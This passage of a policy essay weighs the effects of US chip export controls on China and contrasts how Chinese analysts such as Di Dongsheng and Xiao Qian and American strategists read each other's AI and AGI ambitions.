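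Supporters of US export controls see China's two-generation lag in chips as proof that the controls work. Congressional projections suggest that China won't make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 until 2028, so the controls may have delayed it by several years. Critics reply that China will keep its new skills and suppliers even if Washington lifts the controls. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

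Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so some of the adaptation would have happened anyway. Graylin thinks the controls work narrowly but are becoming less effective more broadly, and that tightening them further would bring smaller benefits. This fits the evidence reasonably well. Whether a few years' delay justifies the controls' downsides again depends on what the rivals are competing for. If AGI could arrive by 2028 and give its owner a decisive advantage, the delay might be extremely valuable, but it would matter much less in a long competition over robots and software.

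The controls also affect how China reads the United States. Graylin found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as his Chinese contacts' main grievance. Several of these contacts argued that companies short of chips are more likely to skimp on safety testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and companies might use extra chips to build bigger models instead of running more tests. But the argument would worry anyone who expected Chinese companies to approach AGI under pressure.

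### How Chinese analysts read the United States

Chinese analysts make many similar claims about the United States. *China's AI Strategy*, by Di Dongsheng, compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality. Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, writes that Americans fear China may reach AGI first and hope to win the whole strategic competition by getting to the "singularity", when AI surpasses human abilities, before China does. He describes China as a skilled craftsman who improves AI one trade at a time.

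Di doubts that the singularity will ever arrive and expects America's AI boom to end like the internet bubble of 2000. Chinese leaders who accepted this would have little reason to join a race, but they might also be slow to react if American AI did begin to improve itself. His account simplifies both countries. Several Chinese companies openly want AGI, as he partly acknowledges, and the Trump administration is divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks has said that winning means getting the world to run on American technology.

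Other Chinese writers put more weight on American export controls than on American ambitions to build AGI. In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset, protected by export controls and alliances, with treating it as a global public good, which she associates with China. The contrast is less clear than she suggests, since China drafted its own AI export controls two months later. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.

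Each side's strategists can also provide evidence for the other's fears. Di, an academic, calls for a "land-grabbing" mentality and recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. A member of Congress who believed that China wanted to make the world dependent on its models could quote him as proof. A Chinese official could do the same with Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win decisively and only then offer China a deal. Neither writer speaks for his government, but officials looking for the other side's real intentions may well find these essays more convincing than its public assurances.
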